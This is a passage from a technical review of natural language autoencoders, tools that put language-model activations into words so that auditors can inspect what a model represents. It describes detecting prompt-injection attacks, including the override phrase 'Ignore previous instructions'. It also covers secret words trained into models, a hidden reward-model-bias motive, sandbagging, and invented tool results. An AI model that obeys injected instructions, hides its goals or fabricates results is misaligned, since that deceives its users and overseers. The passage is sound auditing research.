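Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing verbalizations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so their NLAs do not seem to rely on exact wording or order. But these tests can't rule out a code made of regular false claims. A French translation would still mention Portuguese fishing villages, and the AR could use that mention as a clue.

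Both explanations may be partly right. The NLA trained on final paragraphs shows that information about the end of the text is enough to reach a high FVE, but it doesn't show that the NLA with the false start relied only on that information.

### Starting from quotations

In a comment on the published results, one of the Carthage researchers reported an NLA whose starting examples contained no descriptions. Instead, the warm start trained the AV to write out the last 64 tokens of the text. When the AR received those exact tokens, it reached an FVE of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the control, so copying the text would have earned a higher reward than describing it. But the AV could not recover the words from a single activation. With the AV's attempted quotations, the FVE after the warm start was only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new control.

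Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to 0.67, which the researcher could not distinguish from the new control's result. The first control had reached 0.70 with the ordinary recipe, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between these NLAs may only be variation between runs.

The resulting verbalizations look nothing like the usual three paragraphs. For a text about a web development company cheating a public TV network, the AV wrote promotional prose about the search for a new web developer. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from enemies, it wrote a solemn passage about friendship that ended by repeating "It will be better for", which closely matches the end of the original. In both cases, the AV imitated the style of the text without naming that style.

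This suggests that the reward doesn't require labels for genre and register. An imitation of the text can give the AR similar information, and the AV adopts whichever form its starting examples used. The evidence is thin, because the experiment was quick and the researcher expressed little confidence in it and gave a handful of examples. But it fits the result with false summaries, where very different starting examples led to almost the same FVE.

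A good FVE is therefore no evidence that an NLA's starting examples were well chosen. Two verbalizers could have equal scores but mention quite different things, so an auditor would have to judge the verbalizations by some other standard.

Reinforcement learning can also lead an AV to mention content that the summaries in its starting examples never described. In the NLA for the Haiku variant, references to reward-model bias generally became more frequent during this stage.

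The results may also look better on stronger models. The researcher who studied the Gemma verbalizations found that they mostly described surface features of the text. The researcher considered the Claude examples in the Anthropic paper much better, but those were curated, so the comparison favors the Claude NLAs. Repeating the false-summary experiment on a larger model with the full 100,000 documents would show whether a more capable AV depends less on the content of its starting examples.

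## Whether planted keywords, hidden words and changes of topic are named

The most direct test would insert a rare word or a new subject into ordinary texts and compare how often the verbalizations mention it with and without the insertion. A limited search found no such test of NLAs. The closest experiments plant an instruction in a document, train a secret word into a model, or add a concept vector to a model's activations. Verbalizations mention the planted content in all of them, but often only at certain tokens and layers, so an auditor who reads verbalizations from other tokens or layers can miss it.

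### Instructions inserted into a document

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model processes. A message from the OpenPromptInjection dataset might begin with a film review and then switch to a different task that the attacker chose. This resembles a change of topic, except that the new topic is always presented as a command.

Torrielli and colleagues used each of the four open NLAs to verbalize every token of 800 conversations from this dataset. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged, without seeing the conversation, whether each verbalization described part of an instruction embedded in the input rather than ordinary content. The table shows how often it answered yes for tokens in the user's message.

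| Target model | Inside the inserted text | Elsewhere in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23% | 0.6% |

The low rates elsewhere in the message show that the verbalizers were not just writing about instructions everywhere. But even inside the inserted text, a single verbalization misses the instruction in 66% to 78% of cases, so an auditor would need several verbalizations.

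These rates also overstate how often the verbalizations expose an attack. The judge's answer was yes at 28% to 47% of positions in the system message, where the developer states the legitimate task. Many verbalizations therefore seem to identify a passage as an instruction without indicating that it doesn't belong.

Explicit descriptions of the attack were much rarer. Across the four models, the judge marked about 83,000 verbalizations as "yes", but only 368 verbalizations used a phrase such as "prompt injection", described the passage as an embedded instruction, or described one instruction overriding another. All but two of these came from inside the inserted text. An auditor should take such an explicit description seriously, but its absence is almost no evidence that the text is safe.

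The wording of the attack made some difference. In the plainest version, the attacker appends a new task. In the most elaborate one, the attacker also adds a false answer to the original task and the sentence "Ignore previous instructions". The rate was 17 to 29 percentage points higher inside the inserted text than elsewhere for the plain version, and 23 to 36 points higher for the elaborate one. The verbalizer can easily quote an announcement of the switch, but most of the effect remains without one.

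Nobody seems to have tested text that changes topic without any command. Since verbalizations mostly describe recent text, they would probably describe the new topic soon after it begins, but they might well not mention the change. An auditor would then have to notice it by comparing verbalizations from before and after.

### A single word and the tokens after it

An experiment on analogies provides the closest evidence on planted keywords. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same prompt with 905 different words, recorded the activations, and did arithmetic on them. For example, the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" should give a vector that means roughly "queen". They verbalized the results of 30,176 such calculations and counted how often a verbalization contained the expected answer.

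They did the arithmetic separately at four positions: the word itself and the three tokens that open the assistant's reply (a turn marker, a role name and a line break).

| Target model | At the word | At the turn marker | At the role name | At the line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 54% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87% | 74% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 84% | 0.7% | 23% |
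| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 93% | 0.1% | 87% |

The subtracted word ("man" in the example) almost never appeared in the verbalizations, although it is closely related to the words that did. The verbalizers were therefore responding to the vector's direction and not just listing associated words.

The high rates at the word itself probably overstate how well the method works, because the vectors were artificial and the prompts were short, with only one word of interest. In a long document, a keyword competes with everything around it.

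The drop at the role name matters more for an auditor. The answer nearly disappears there on all four models, but on Llama it returns at the next token in 87% of verbalizations. Llama had evidently retained the word, since its later activations still carried it. A verbalization at the role name alone would have suggested the opposite.

### Secret words that the text never contains

The Taboo copies are a harder test, because the secret word comes from the model's training and is normally absent from the conversation. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 such copies of Qwen3-8B with 100 prompts each. For every prompt, they took one verbalization at the token that opens the assistant's turn and gave it to Claude Opus 4.8, which made three guesses at the secret word. They counted a success if any guess was correct.

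Allowing three guesses makes this test more lenient than searching for the word, because a verbalization about planets and tides could earn credit for "moon". This may not matter much in practice. In experiments by Torrielli and colleagues, the judge also accepted verbalizations that only hinted at the secret word, but 88% to 93% of those it accepted contained the word.

Some words were easier to recover than others. On Gemma-3-27B, the verbalizations for the copy that hid "snow" contained the word at 34% of positions, compared with 19% for "ship". "Ship" also had the lowest rate on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, but not on Gemma-3-12B.

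A word can also appear often in the verbalizations without being the secret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested 20 Taboo copies of each of the four open models and checked how often the verbalizations for one copy contained another copy's secret. On Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared for 40% of the readings from copies with a different secret. A researcher who tested only the copy that hides "book" would have recorded a strong result without seeing this problem. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser extent, while most other words rarely appeared for the wrong copy.

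#### Subtracting the original model

In these tests, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the same neutral prompt to a Taboo copy and to the original model, subtracted the original's activation from the copy's at the same token, and verbalized the difference. This should remove most of what the two models have in common, such as the genre of the text and the last word, and leave mainly what the Taboo training changed. If that shared content displaces the secret word from ordinary verbalizations, the subtraction should make the word more likely to appear.

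It recovered the secret word for most copies, and it worked best at tokens before the user's message. The activations there are identical for every prompt, so for most copies, a given token yielded the word for either almost all prompts or almost none. Inside the user's message, success rates were mostly below 30%, but fewer copies failed completely at any given token.

Other familiar content remained after the subtraction. The researchers also tested three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The verbalizations of the differences typically opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". These labels recurred in nearly all the verbalizations, but the subject of the harmful training appeared in only some. The language model that read the verbalizations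 treated the labels as the main finding and rarely mentioned the harmful behavior in its conclusions.

This is probably the clearest case of unimportant content obscuring what an auditor needs. The subject of the training often appeared in the output, but the labels appeared more consistently, and the reader mistook consistency for importance. The error was therefore partly the reader's, and an auditor who knows that NLAs write such labels everywhere could discount them.

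#### Does one fact crowd out another?

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also searched the verbalizations for words about concealment, such as "hint", "clue" and "secret word". On three of the four models, the tokens that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal the concealment, and vice versa. They suggest that when one concept dominates a short verbalization, it may crowd out the other.

That would be troubling, because an auditor would want both facts. But the model may instead represent them at different tokens, in which case neither crowded out the other. The secret word was easiest to find at the tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers that divide the conversation, whereas the concealment vocabulary was most common inside the system message. In Gemma-3-12B, both facts appeared mainly at the same token, the word "a" in the system prompt, which slightly supports this explanation.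 Longer verbalizations of the same activations would help decide between the explanations, because the missing fact should appear in them if crowding is the problem.

The vocabulary list is also a rough measure, because Claude wrote it and the researchers did not check how often its phrases appear for models that conceal nothing.

### Which token to read

Results differ on where secret words are easiest to find. Bazzani and Mossing found them far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the assistant's turn was the least informative part of the prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, Torrielli and colleagues found the word at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of positions in the reply. On Gemma-3-27B, they found it at 24% of positions in the user's message and 28% in the reply.

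The studies may disagree because their methods differ. Blasi Núñez and colleagues verbalized differences between models, while the other two teams verbalized ordinary activations. Bazzani and Mossing also used a different target model and trained their own NLAs. Whatever the reason, an auditor can't assume that the best token in one study will be the best in another.

Torrielli and colleagues looked for a systematic way to choose tokens. They measured 13 properties of the target model's computation, including its uncertainty about the next token and how far its activation had moved since the previous one. They also trained a simple statistical model that used only the structure of the chat: who was speaking, which part of the conversation the token belonged to, and how far along it was. The statistical model picked out the relevant tokens better than the best single measurement in 12 of the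 14 combinations of dataset and target model they tested.

An audit counted as successful if at least one verbalization was relevant. When chat structure guided the choice of tokens, reading 5% of them was usually enough. That is about seven verbalizations for a typical prompt injection conversation and four for a Taboo conversation. The table compares the success rate with that of reading every token.

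| Tokens read | Prompt injection | Taboo |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, chosen by chat structure | 99.5% | 95.8% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 76.1% | 59.4% |

An auditor should expect less help than this in a real investigation. The statistical model was trained on other conversations from the same dataset, in which the judge had already marked the relevant verbalizations. Nobody can supply those labels when the problem is unknown. The model also benefited because each dataset puts the problem in a fixed part of the conversation. The figures for random choice are the safer guide. Judging by them, an auditor should probably take more readings and spread them across the conversation.

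### Which layer to read

The layer an activation comes from matters as well as the token, as researchers already saw on the Haiku variant. Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. But for the Taboo copies with the secret words snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag, the NLA revealed the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an early layer.

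An AV can read a layer it never trained on because the layers share a format. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and an activation is that total at one point. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that useful information can be found at different depths. They don't establish why these six words become harder to read by layer 24. One possible reason is that a component added early makes up a shrinking share of the total as later layers add to it, unless they reinforce it.

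As an invented example, suppose the secret word contributes a component of length 1 to an early activation of length 5. If the activation grows to length 20 by layer 24 and the component doesn't change, the component's share of the squared length falls from 4% to 0.25%. Because the NLA rescales activations to a fixed length, the AV then receives the word's component at a quarter of its earlier strength. Later layers might also remove the word.

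#### Planting a concept as a vector

Nobody knows exactly where the secret word enters the computation in the Taboo copies. Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test in which they controlled where a concept entered. They took 58 concepts from earlier work and built a vector for each by contrasting the model's activations on 64 pairs of passages. They excluded xylophones because adding that vector did not make Qwen3-8B write about xylophones.

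They then ran the model on 48 educational web texts, adding a concept's vector to every token at layer 12. In the standard version, the added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the verbalization was noticeably about the concept, counting synonyms and clear drift towards it. The baseline NLA revealed the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than layer 24.

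This fits the running-total explanation. Just after the addition, the planted vector accounts for about half of the activation's squared length, assuming it is perpendicular to the rest. If the rest triples in length by layer 24 and the planted vector stays the same, the vector's share falls to a tenth.

The calculation also shows how strong the planted signal is. A fact an auditor cares about will rarely make up half of an activation. The test is good for comparing layers and verbalizers, but a high score wouldn't show that a verbalizer detects faint concepts in ordinary use.

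#### Giving the verbalizer 28 layers

In Bazzani and Mossing's multilayer NLA, the AV receives 28 activations for the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35, so the AV doesn't depend on a single layer. Each activation has its own place in the prompt. The AR still reconstructs only the activation at layer 24.

The multilayer NLA recovered the six early secret words and the planted concepts more often than the baseline. The researchers note that the gain on planted concepts is unsurprising, because layer 12 is now among the inputs. The gain on secret words is better evidence, although the researchers had chosen those six copies because early layers worked better for them. On the remaining evaluations, the NLA did about as well as the baseline or better.

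The extra inputs give the AV more information, but training still doesn't reward it for mentioning a fact from layer 10 that doesn't help the AR rebuild layer 24. A possible remedy is to train the AR to reconstruct other layers too. Bazzani and Mossing tried two designs for this, with layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and saw no clear benefit from either.

### Averaging over a span of text

Reading more tokens makes a miss less likely, but each verbalization takes time and money. Bazzani and Mossing therefore tried mean pooling, in which one verbalization describes the average of several neighboring activations. Averaging over 16 tokens would let an auditor cover a 10,000-token transcript with 625 verbalizations.

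Averaging over 16 tokens can dilute a fact. Its component keeps only a sixteenth of its length if the fact is present at one token, but its full length if the fact is present at all 16.

But averaging also changes the rest of the activation. Suppose each token has its own component, in a direction unrelated to the others. The average of 16 such components of equal length is a quarter as long as each one, because unrelated directions partly cancel (√16 ÷ 16 = 1/4). Relative to this background, a fact present at all 16 tokens becomes four times as prominent, while a fact present at only one token becomes a quarter as prominent.

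The same calculation works for other widths. In this table, 1 stands for a fact's prominence at a single token where it is present.

| Tokens averaged | Fact present at 1 token | Fact present at 16 neighboring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 64 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 256 | 1/16 | 1 |

As the average covers more tokens, a fact that occupies a single token fades from the start, while one that occupies a longer passage becomes clearer until the average covers the whole passage, then fades as unrelated tokens come in. Real activations follow this less neatly because neighboring tokens have a lot in common, but Bazzani and Mossing observed both patterns.

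#### Secret words and invented results

On the Taboo copies, recovery fell steadily as the average grew wider, as the calculation predicts for a word concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn.

To study a fact that extends over a passage, Bazzani and Mossing built 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier, finding a citation or checking a status. The tasks were impossible because a required tool was broken. They kept the tasks in which Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing information without admitting it, and averaged activations in a window around the invented value.

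Claude Opus 4.8 read 48 sampled verbalizations of each average and scored each one from 0 to 10 for how strongly it indicated a fabrication. A score of at least 7 counted as a success. Successful verbalizations contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without a fabrication, about 1% of verbalizations reached the threshold.

Here, individual activations throughout the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, and averaging them made it clearer. The success rate fell when the averaging window extended beyond the passage.

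An auditor therefore can't choose the best width without some idea of how much of the passage the model represents the fact in. Wide averages suit something represented throughout the passage, while single tokens are better for finding a secret word. The fabrication results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare different NLAs. The finding about width is based on averages over three runs and several stages of training.

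#### Training on averages

An ordinary NLA is not trained on averaged activations, so it might fail on one even if the average still contains the fact. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a multiscale NLA. Three quarters of its training examples were single tokens, and the rest were averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. It received the averages from the same 28 layers as the multilayer NLA, and its AR reconstructed the average at layer 24.

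With wide averages, the multiscale NLA recovered more secret words and more planted concepts than the multilayer NLA, although both received the same kind of input. Some of the apparent dilution must therefore have been the multilayer NLA's failure to describe facts that were still in the average.

The multiscale NLA also did better than the multilayer NLA on the Taboo copies when it read single tokens, and did similarly on most other evaluations. Bazzani and Mossing don't know why it improved there. The single-token input had not changed, which again suggests that the multilayer NLA was leaving out words that the activations contained.

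#### Letting training choose the weights

Mean pooling gives every token in the window the same weight. Bazzani and Mossing's attention pooling instead learns which earlier tokens to draw on. It produces one extra vector for the AV:

z(t) = Σ wₛ · V h(s), where wₛ is proportional to exp(τ · cos(h(t), K h(s)))

Here h(t) is the layer-24 activation at the current token, and h(s) is the activation at an earlier token. Training adjusts the matrices K and V and the number τ. The cosine measures how well the earlier token matches the current one, and the weights wₛ add up to 1.

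For example, suppose that τ is 10 and that, of 100 earlier tokens, one has a cosine of 0.5 and the other 99 have a cosine of 0. The matching token then gets a weight of e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 99), or about 0.6, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. A fact present at only one earlier token can therefore survive if the pooling has learned to match it.

The researchers added this vector to the 28 activations of the multilayer NLA. The new version was better at identifying the historical period of a passage and performed about the same on the other evaluations. Clues to the period, such as old-fashioned words, may be scattered across a text, so access to earlier tokens plausibly helps. The Taboo test already uses the token where the secret word is easiest to find, so earlier tokens have less to add.

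The NLA that receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens separately also did better on the historical period. It showed no clear difference elsewhere, though it recovered fewer secret words early in training.

### Why a fact is missing from a verbalization

When a verbalization doesn't mention a fact, the fact may be absent from that activation, the AV may have left it out, or the fact may appear only at another token. The verbalization reads the same in all three cases, but an auditor can respond to each one differently.

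The first thing to try is reading other tokens. In the analogy experiment, moving by one token took Llama's verbalizations from almost never containing the answer to containing it 87% of the time. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that when one token before the user's message did not reveal a secret word, another usually did, and they recommend inspecting several of these tokens together.

If checking the neighboring tokens turns up nothing, the auditor can draw more verbalizations of the same activation. The AV samples its words at random, so a fact may appear in only some verbalizations. A fact that appears in 5% of them has about a 91% chance of appearing at least once in 48.

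More samples also bring more false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the fabrication test, 48 verbalizations of a passage where the claim is false have a 38% chance of making the claim at least once. A single mention among 48 is therefore weak evidence, and the auditor should compare how often the claim appears with how often it appears for similar passages where it is known to be false.

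Drawing more samples won't help if the AV never mentions the fact. Denamganaï highlights a result from Chalnev that shows how much a distinctive description can omit. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than his verbalizer did.

An auditor needs another tool to find out whether an activation contains a fact that the AV omits. A linear probe works for a property with labeled examples. For a concept without labeled examples, an auditor can use Concept Lens, a method from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026). It puts a candidate phrase such as "black hole" into a fixed prompt, derives a vector for the phrase from the model's activations, and measures how well that vector matches the activation under study. It then ranks the phrase against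 other candidates and the words in the model's vocabulary.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that require the model to work out an unstated concept before answering. When they supplied the correct concept as a candidate, it ranked among the top ten for 80% to 99% of the prompts, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the method generated the candidates itself, the range was 23% to 62%. The method is therefore more useful for checking for a concept an auditor already suspects than for discovering one the auditor hasn't thought of.

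If Concept Lens ranks the concept highly and the verbalizations never mention it, the AV is probably leaving it out. A low rank is weaker evidence, because Concept Lens also misses concepts that the model presumably needed to reach its answer. Success at any of a range of middle layers counts as a success for Concept Lens, so a fair comparison with an NLA should look beyond the one layer the NLA reads.

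If an auditor can show that the AV omits a fact, the remedy still depends on why. Bazzani and Mossing distinguish between facts that training doesn't reward the AV for reporting and facts that training does reward but the AV hasn't yet learned to report. Longer training could help with the second kind of omission but make the first kind worse.

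## Whether better reconstruction brings out more useful facts

Continued training usually improves an NLA's reconstructions, but it doesn't always make the verbalizations more useful. In the Anthropic team's tests, verbalizations became more informative as FVE rose. On Qwen3-8B, every test score improved early in training, but some then fell while reconstruction kept getting better.

### Five tests on three Claude models

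Nobody can list everything an activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose five situations in which they could anticipate part of the content. They then measured how well a grader could recover that information from verbalizations at different stages of training. The tests include:

- Classification, in which the grader assigns the input to a category.
- A test of user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the context implies.
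- CoT Hints, which uses the questions with black squares and asks whether the marked options are correct.
- Safety Sandbagging, which concerns whether an assistant answered as it did out of ethical concern, for example when asked about bypassing electronic locks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The three training runs differed in length and in computation per step, so they plotted the scores against FVE. Scores rose with FVE on all three models, though some gains were small. On Opus 4.6, Classification rose only from 83% to 86%, so the NLA had reached nearly all of that score before reinforcement learning began. The researchers suggest the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or the test may be noisy.

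FVE was a poor guide to which of the three NLAs was most informative. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but the best scores on four of the five tests. Opus 4.6 is a more capable model, which may matter more than a difference in FVE. The researchers caution against treating the three curves as a controlled comparison.

A language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The rising scores therefore show only that the verbalizations convey more of what the input implies, not that they reveal anything hidden.

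Other results in the same paper are less steady. For the Haiku variant with the hidden motive, the researchers counted terms for reward-model bias in verbalizations of nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. The count generally rose during training but spiked about halfway through. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the word count may be noisy or that an NLA's recall of any one concept may fluctuate.

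They also turned four training checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 AV into activation oracles. All four beat an oracle that had no prior training in turning activations into text. But additional reinforcement learning did not consistently help, and the checkpoint from just after the warm start sometimes beat later ones. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction, so small differences between the checkpoints mean little.

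### Knowledge that Qwen3-8B does not report

Bazzani and Mossing wanted tests that a model could not pass just by reading the text. They looked for facts that help a model predict the next word but assistant training probably doesn't teach it to state. For example, teenagers and forty-year-olds write different blog posts, so a good predictor should infer the author's age even if nobody asks about it.

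| Attribute | Texts | Possible answers | Positions read per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogger's age | 901 blog posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 or over | 8 |
| Period of the prose | 996 book excerpts | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 | 4 |
| Writer's native language | 849 English essays | Nine languages, including English | 5 |

The researchers removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. For each remaining text, the NLA verbalized activations at randomly chosen positions, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how strongly the verbalizations supported each answer. A judgment split evenly between answers earned partial credit. Every class counted equally in the score, so random guessing would score about 33% on age and period and 11% on native language.

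Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from verbalizations of its own activations than from the texts. The AV receives only activations, so any information specific to a text must have passed through them. Bazzani and Mossing take this as a sign that Qwen3-8B had inferred something about the author while reading but did not use it when asked directly.

However, the comparison is not quite even. Qwen3-8B received eight verbalizations for each position, or 64 for a blog post, and the AV had already trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the advantage may come from putting the clues into a form that is easier for Qwen3-8B to use. Denamganaï describes Pando, a benchmark that addresses the same problem, in which a tool appears to benefit from access to a model's internals but is only better at drawing out an answer.

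A useful control would be to train a copy of Qwen3-8B to write similar summaries directly from the text, then give those summaries to Qwen3-8B. If it did as well with them as with the summaries made from activations, the test would be weak evidence that activations are a better source than the text.

The tests do not work when Claude Opus 4.8 is the target model, because it answers better from the text alone, which leaves less unreported knowledge for a verbalizer to bring out. Bazzani and Mossing expect the tests to work for models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability. For a stronger model, researchers would need to find other attributes that help with prediction but that the model can't reliably report.

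### Naming the technique behind a math answer

Another of their tests checks whether a verbalization mentions how the model solved a problem. Qwen3-8B received 4,913 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, along with ten worked examples of the answer format. It had to reply immediately with a number, so any intermediate reasoning had to happen in its activations. The NLA read the activation at the colon in "Answer:", the last token before the reply.

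The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the problem, Qwen3-8B's answer, the correct answer and one verbalization. Claude judged whether the verbalization named a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula", which relates the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. The researchers sampled five verbalizations per problem and counted the problem as a success if any of the five passed.

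This test is lenient because the judge checks whether a technique is plausible for the problem, not whether Qwen3-8B used it. An AV that detects a problem about polynomial roots could mention Vieta's formula just because the two often go together. A high score therefore shows that verbalizations convey the type of problem and a sensible method, but not necessarily the computation that produced the answer.

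Counting the best of five also gives varied samples a higher score. Suppose each verbalization has a 20% chance of naming a plausible technique. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if they are independent, but only 20% if all five always make the same claim. The score could therefore fall during training because the samples became more alike, even if the average verbalization stayed equally informative.

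### What changes after the first 100 iterations

Bazzani and Mossing tracked these scores over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. They averaged the scores across 12 training runs, with three random seeds for each of four versions of the NLA. A seed sets the random choices in a run, so using several shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the scores went in different directions.

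| What the verbalization should reveal | After iteration 100 | Explanation the researchers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Secret words and planted concepts | Improves for most of training | Rewarded but not yet fully learned |
| Historical period and math technique | Declines | In the activation but not worth its tokens |
| Blogger's age and the influence of a misleading hint | Shows little improvement | Not in the activation |

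The early improvement agrees with the Anthropic results. Just after the warm start, an AV is bad at reading activations, so almost any progress should help both reconstruction and the tests. Later gains in reconstruction come more slowly. For the Claude NLAs, FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If the same holds on Qwen3-8B, going from 100 to 500 iterations adds about as much FVE as going from 20 to 100. In those later iterations, the AV may be learning finer details that help the AR but not an auditor.

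The two teams' results can both be right, because the teams tested different facts on different models. A marked option or a user's occupation may help reconstruction more than the period of a book does. The runs also differ in model, data and computation, so it is hard to tell whether the Anthropic runs reached the stage at which some of the Qwen3-8B scores began to fall.

Averaging 12 runs makes it less likely that the declines come from one unlucky seed, but the error bands on the published curves reflect the choice of test items, not the variation between training runs. The average also combines four versions of the NLA, which may not all follow the same curve.

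Denamganaï reports a similar pattern from work by Anurin, who found that reinforcement learning raised FVE while the verbalizations' success at revealing implanted behaviors fell or fluctuated. When Anurin gave one model's verbalizations to another model's AR, reconstruction worsened by roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning, so a large part of that gain must come from content that is useful across models. Anurin concludes that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt. Better summaries would help an auditor very little with a behavior that exists only in one model's weights.

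### When the information may not be there

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little about the blogger's age or the influence of a hint. Both scores changed little with further training or with changes to the NLA, including access to more layers and earlier tokens. If the activations had contained information that the AV was missing, at least one of these changes might have helped.

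Their second piece of evidence about age is that Claude Opus 4.8 is much worse at inferring a blogger's age from the text than at identifying the period or the writer's native language. The activation is computed from the text, so it can't contain more evidence of age than the text does, apart from anything the model has memorized about the blog.

As tentative evidence, they cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behavior.

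A score that stays flat could also mean that the AV omits the information at every stage of training. If a linear probe on the same activations identified the age much more accurately than the verbalizations did, it would be wrong to conclude that the activations lack that information.

### When training has not finished

The AV kept getting better at reporting the secret words and planted concepts for most of training. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that better training methods might bring further gains without changing the reward. This fits the simplified model of the reward, in which naming a concept that takes up much of the activation increases the AV's reward, and the AV can learn a general habit of naming unusual words.

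Longer training is not always better for an auditor, even when it improves results on these tests. An NLA at iteration 500 is better at finding a secret word than one at iteration 100, but worse at revealing the period of a text. The best stopping point therefore depends on which fact the auditor needs to find, and the auditor may not yet know to look for it.

### When useful facts lose their place

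The declining scores are the most worrying for audits. The target model does not change during NLA training, so if a verbalization at iteration 100 correctly conveyed the period from a given activation, the same activation still contains that information at iteration 500. The decline therefore can't be because the activation lacks the information or because the AV never learned to report it.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, as training continues, the AV may replace a fact that helps reconstruction a little with words that help more, such as quotations from the text. This crowding-out hypothesis is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not test it by changing how much content has to compete for space.

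At least three other processes could produce the same decline:

- The verbalizations may become less varied, which would lower the math score in particular because any one of five samples can earn a success.
- They may become harder to read. Writing quality fell steadily during training in the Claude NLAs, and a judge may miss a fact in a confused paragraph.
- The AV may lose a skill that its training rarely uses. It trained on web pages, where it seldom needs to distinguish prose from 1750 and prose from 1850, so the reward may do little to preserve that distinction even when there is plenty of space.

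The last possibility is easy to confuse with crowding out, because in both cases the reward is too weak to preserve the fact. But a longer verbalization would help if facts were competing for tokens, while more old books in the training data would help if the AV was losing practice.

The closest existing intervention is the pair of Carthage experiments in Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). But the sentence they planted had nothing to do with the activations. Training removed it under a 150-token limit, which shows that training can remove useless text, but not that it drops a true and somewhat useful fact in favor of a more useful one.

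### An experiment that would isolate crowding out

The simplest test would be to raise the token limit and see whether the missing facts return, but the result would be hard to interpret. A longer verbalization has more chances to mention any fact, even by guessing. The AV might also not use the extra space, since the KL penalty keeps it close to the length and style of its starting examples.

A better experiment would keep the length fixed and make the competing content worthless. Bazzani and Mossing have already shown that an AR can reconstruct much of an activation from the last 12 tokens of the text. If the AR received those tokens directly, alongside the verbalization, the AV would gain almost nothing by quoting them. The experiment could run as follows:

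1. Train an ordinary NLA for 100 iterations and make two copies.
2. In one copy, give the AR the last 12 tokens of the text that produced the activation. In the other, give it 12 tokens from an unrelated text.
3. Train only the ARs for a while, so that each one adapts to its new input.
4. Resume reinforcement learning on both copies up to iteration 500, with the same data, token limit and KL penalty, and repeat with several seeds.
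5. Compare how often individual verbalizations reveal the period or the math technique.

The decline should be smaller in the copy whose AR receives the real tokens if quotations had been crowding out these facts, and about the same in both copies if it comes from lost variety, poor writing or lack of practice. Scoring verbalizations one at a time would also prevent a loss of variety from lowering the math score by itself.

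The researchers should use test excerpts whose last 12 tokens give no clue to the period. If those tokens contain an old-fashioned word, the AR can infer the period from them, so mentioning the period in the verbalization becomes less useful. A null result would rule out only competition from recent text, because descriptions of genre or predictions of the next word could still be taking up space in the verbalization.

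Another check would take less compute because it needs no new reinforcement learning. Researchers could take late verbalizations of old prose and add a ten-token statement that correctly says what period the prose is from, either at the end or in place of a ten-token quotation. They would measure the reconstruction error in each case. As a control, they would repeat the test with a false period, since any added text might disturb the AR.

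As a hypothetical example, suppose the statement reduces the error by 0.002 and the quotation reduces it by 0.005. Adding the statement at the end would then lower the error by 0.002, but replacing the quotation with it would raise the error by 0.003. Crowding out requires both results. If adding a correct period lowers the error no more than adding a false one, the statement is of no use to that AR, and extra space alone would not bring the statement back. The researchers should repeat the check with the AR from iteration 100, because the later AR may have lost the ability to use such a statement.

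Until someone runs such a test, an auditor can partly avoid the problem by keeping AVs from several stages of training and applying them all to the same activations. This multiplies the work of reading, but an earlier AV may mention a fact that a later one leaves out. Bazzani and Mossing also recommend judging NLAs on many kinds of tests, particularly ones that resemble real audits and have known answers, because a change that improves one score may leave another unchanged or lower it.

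## Whether a verbalization separates true claims from false ones

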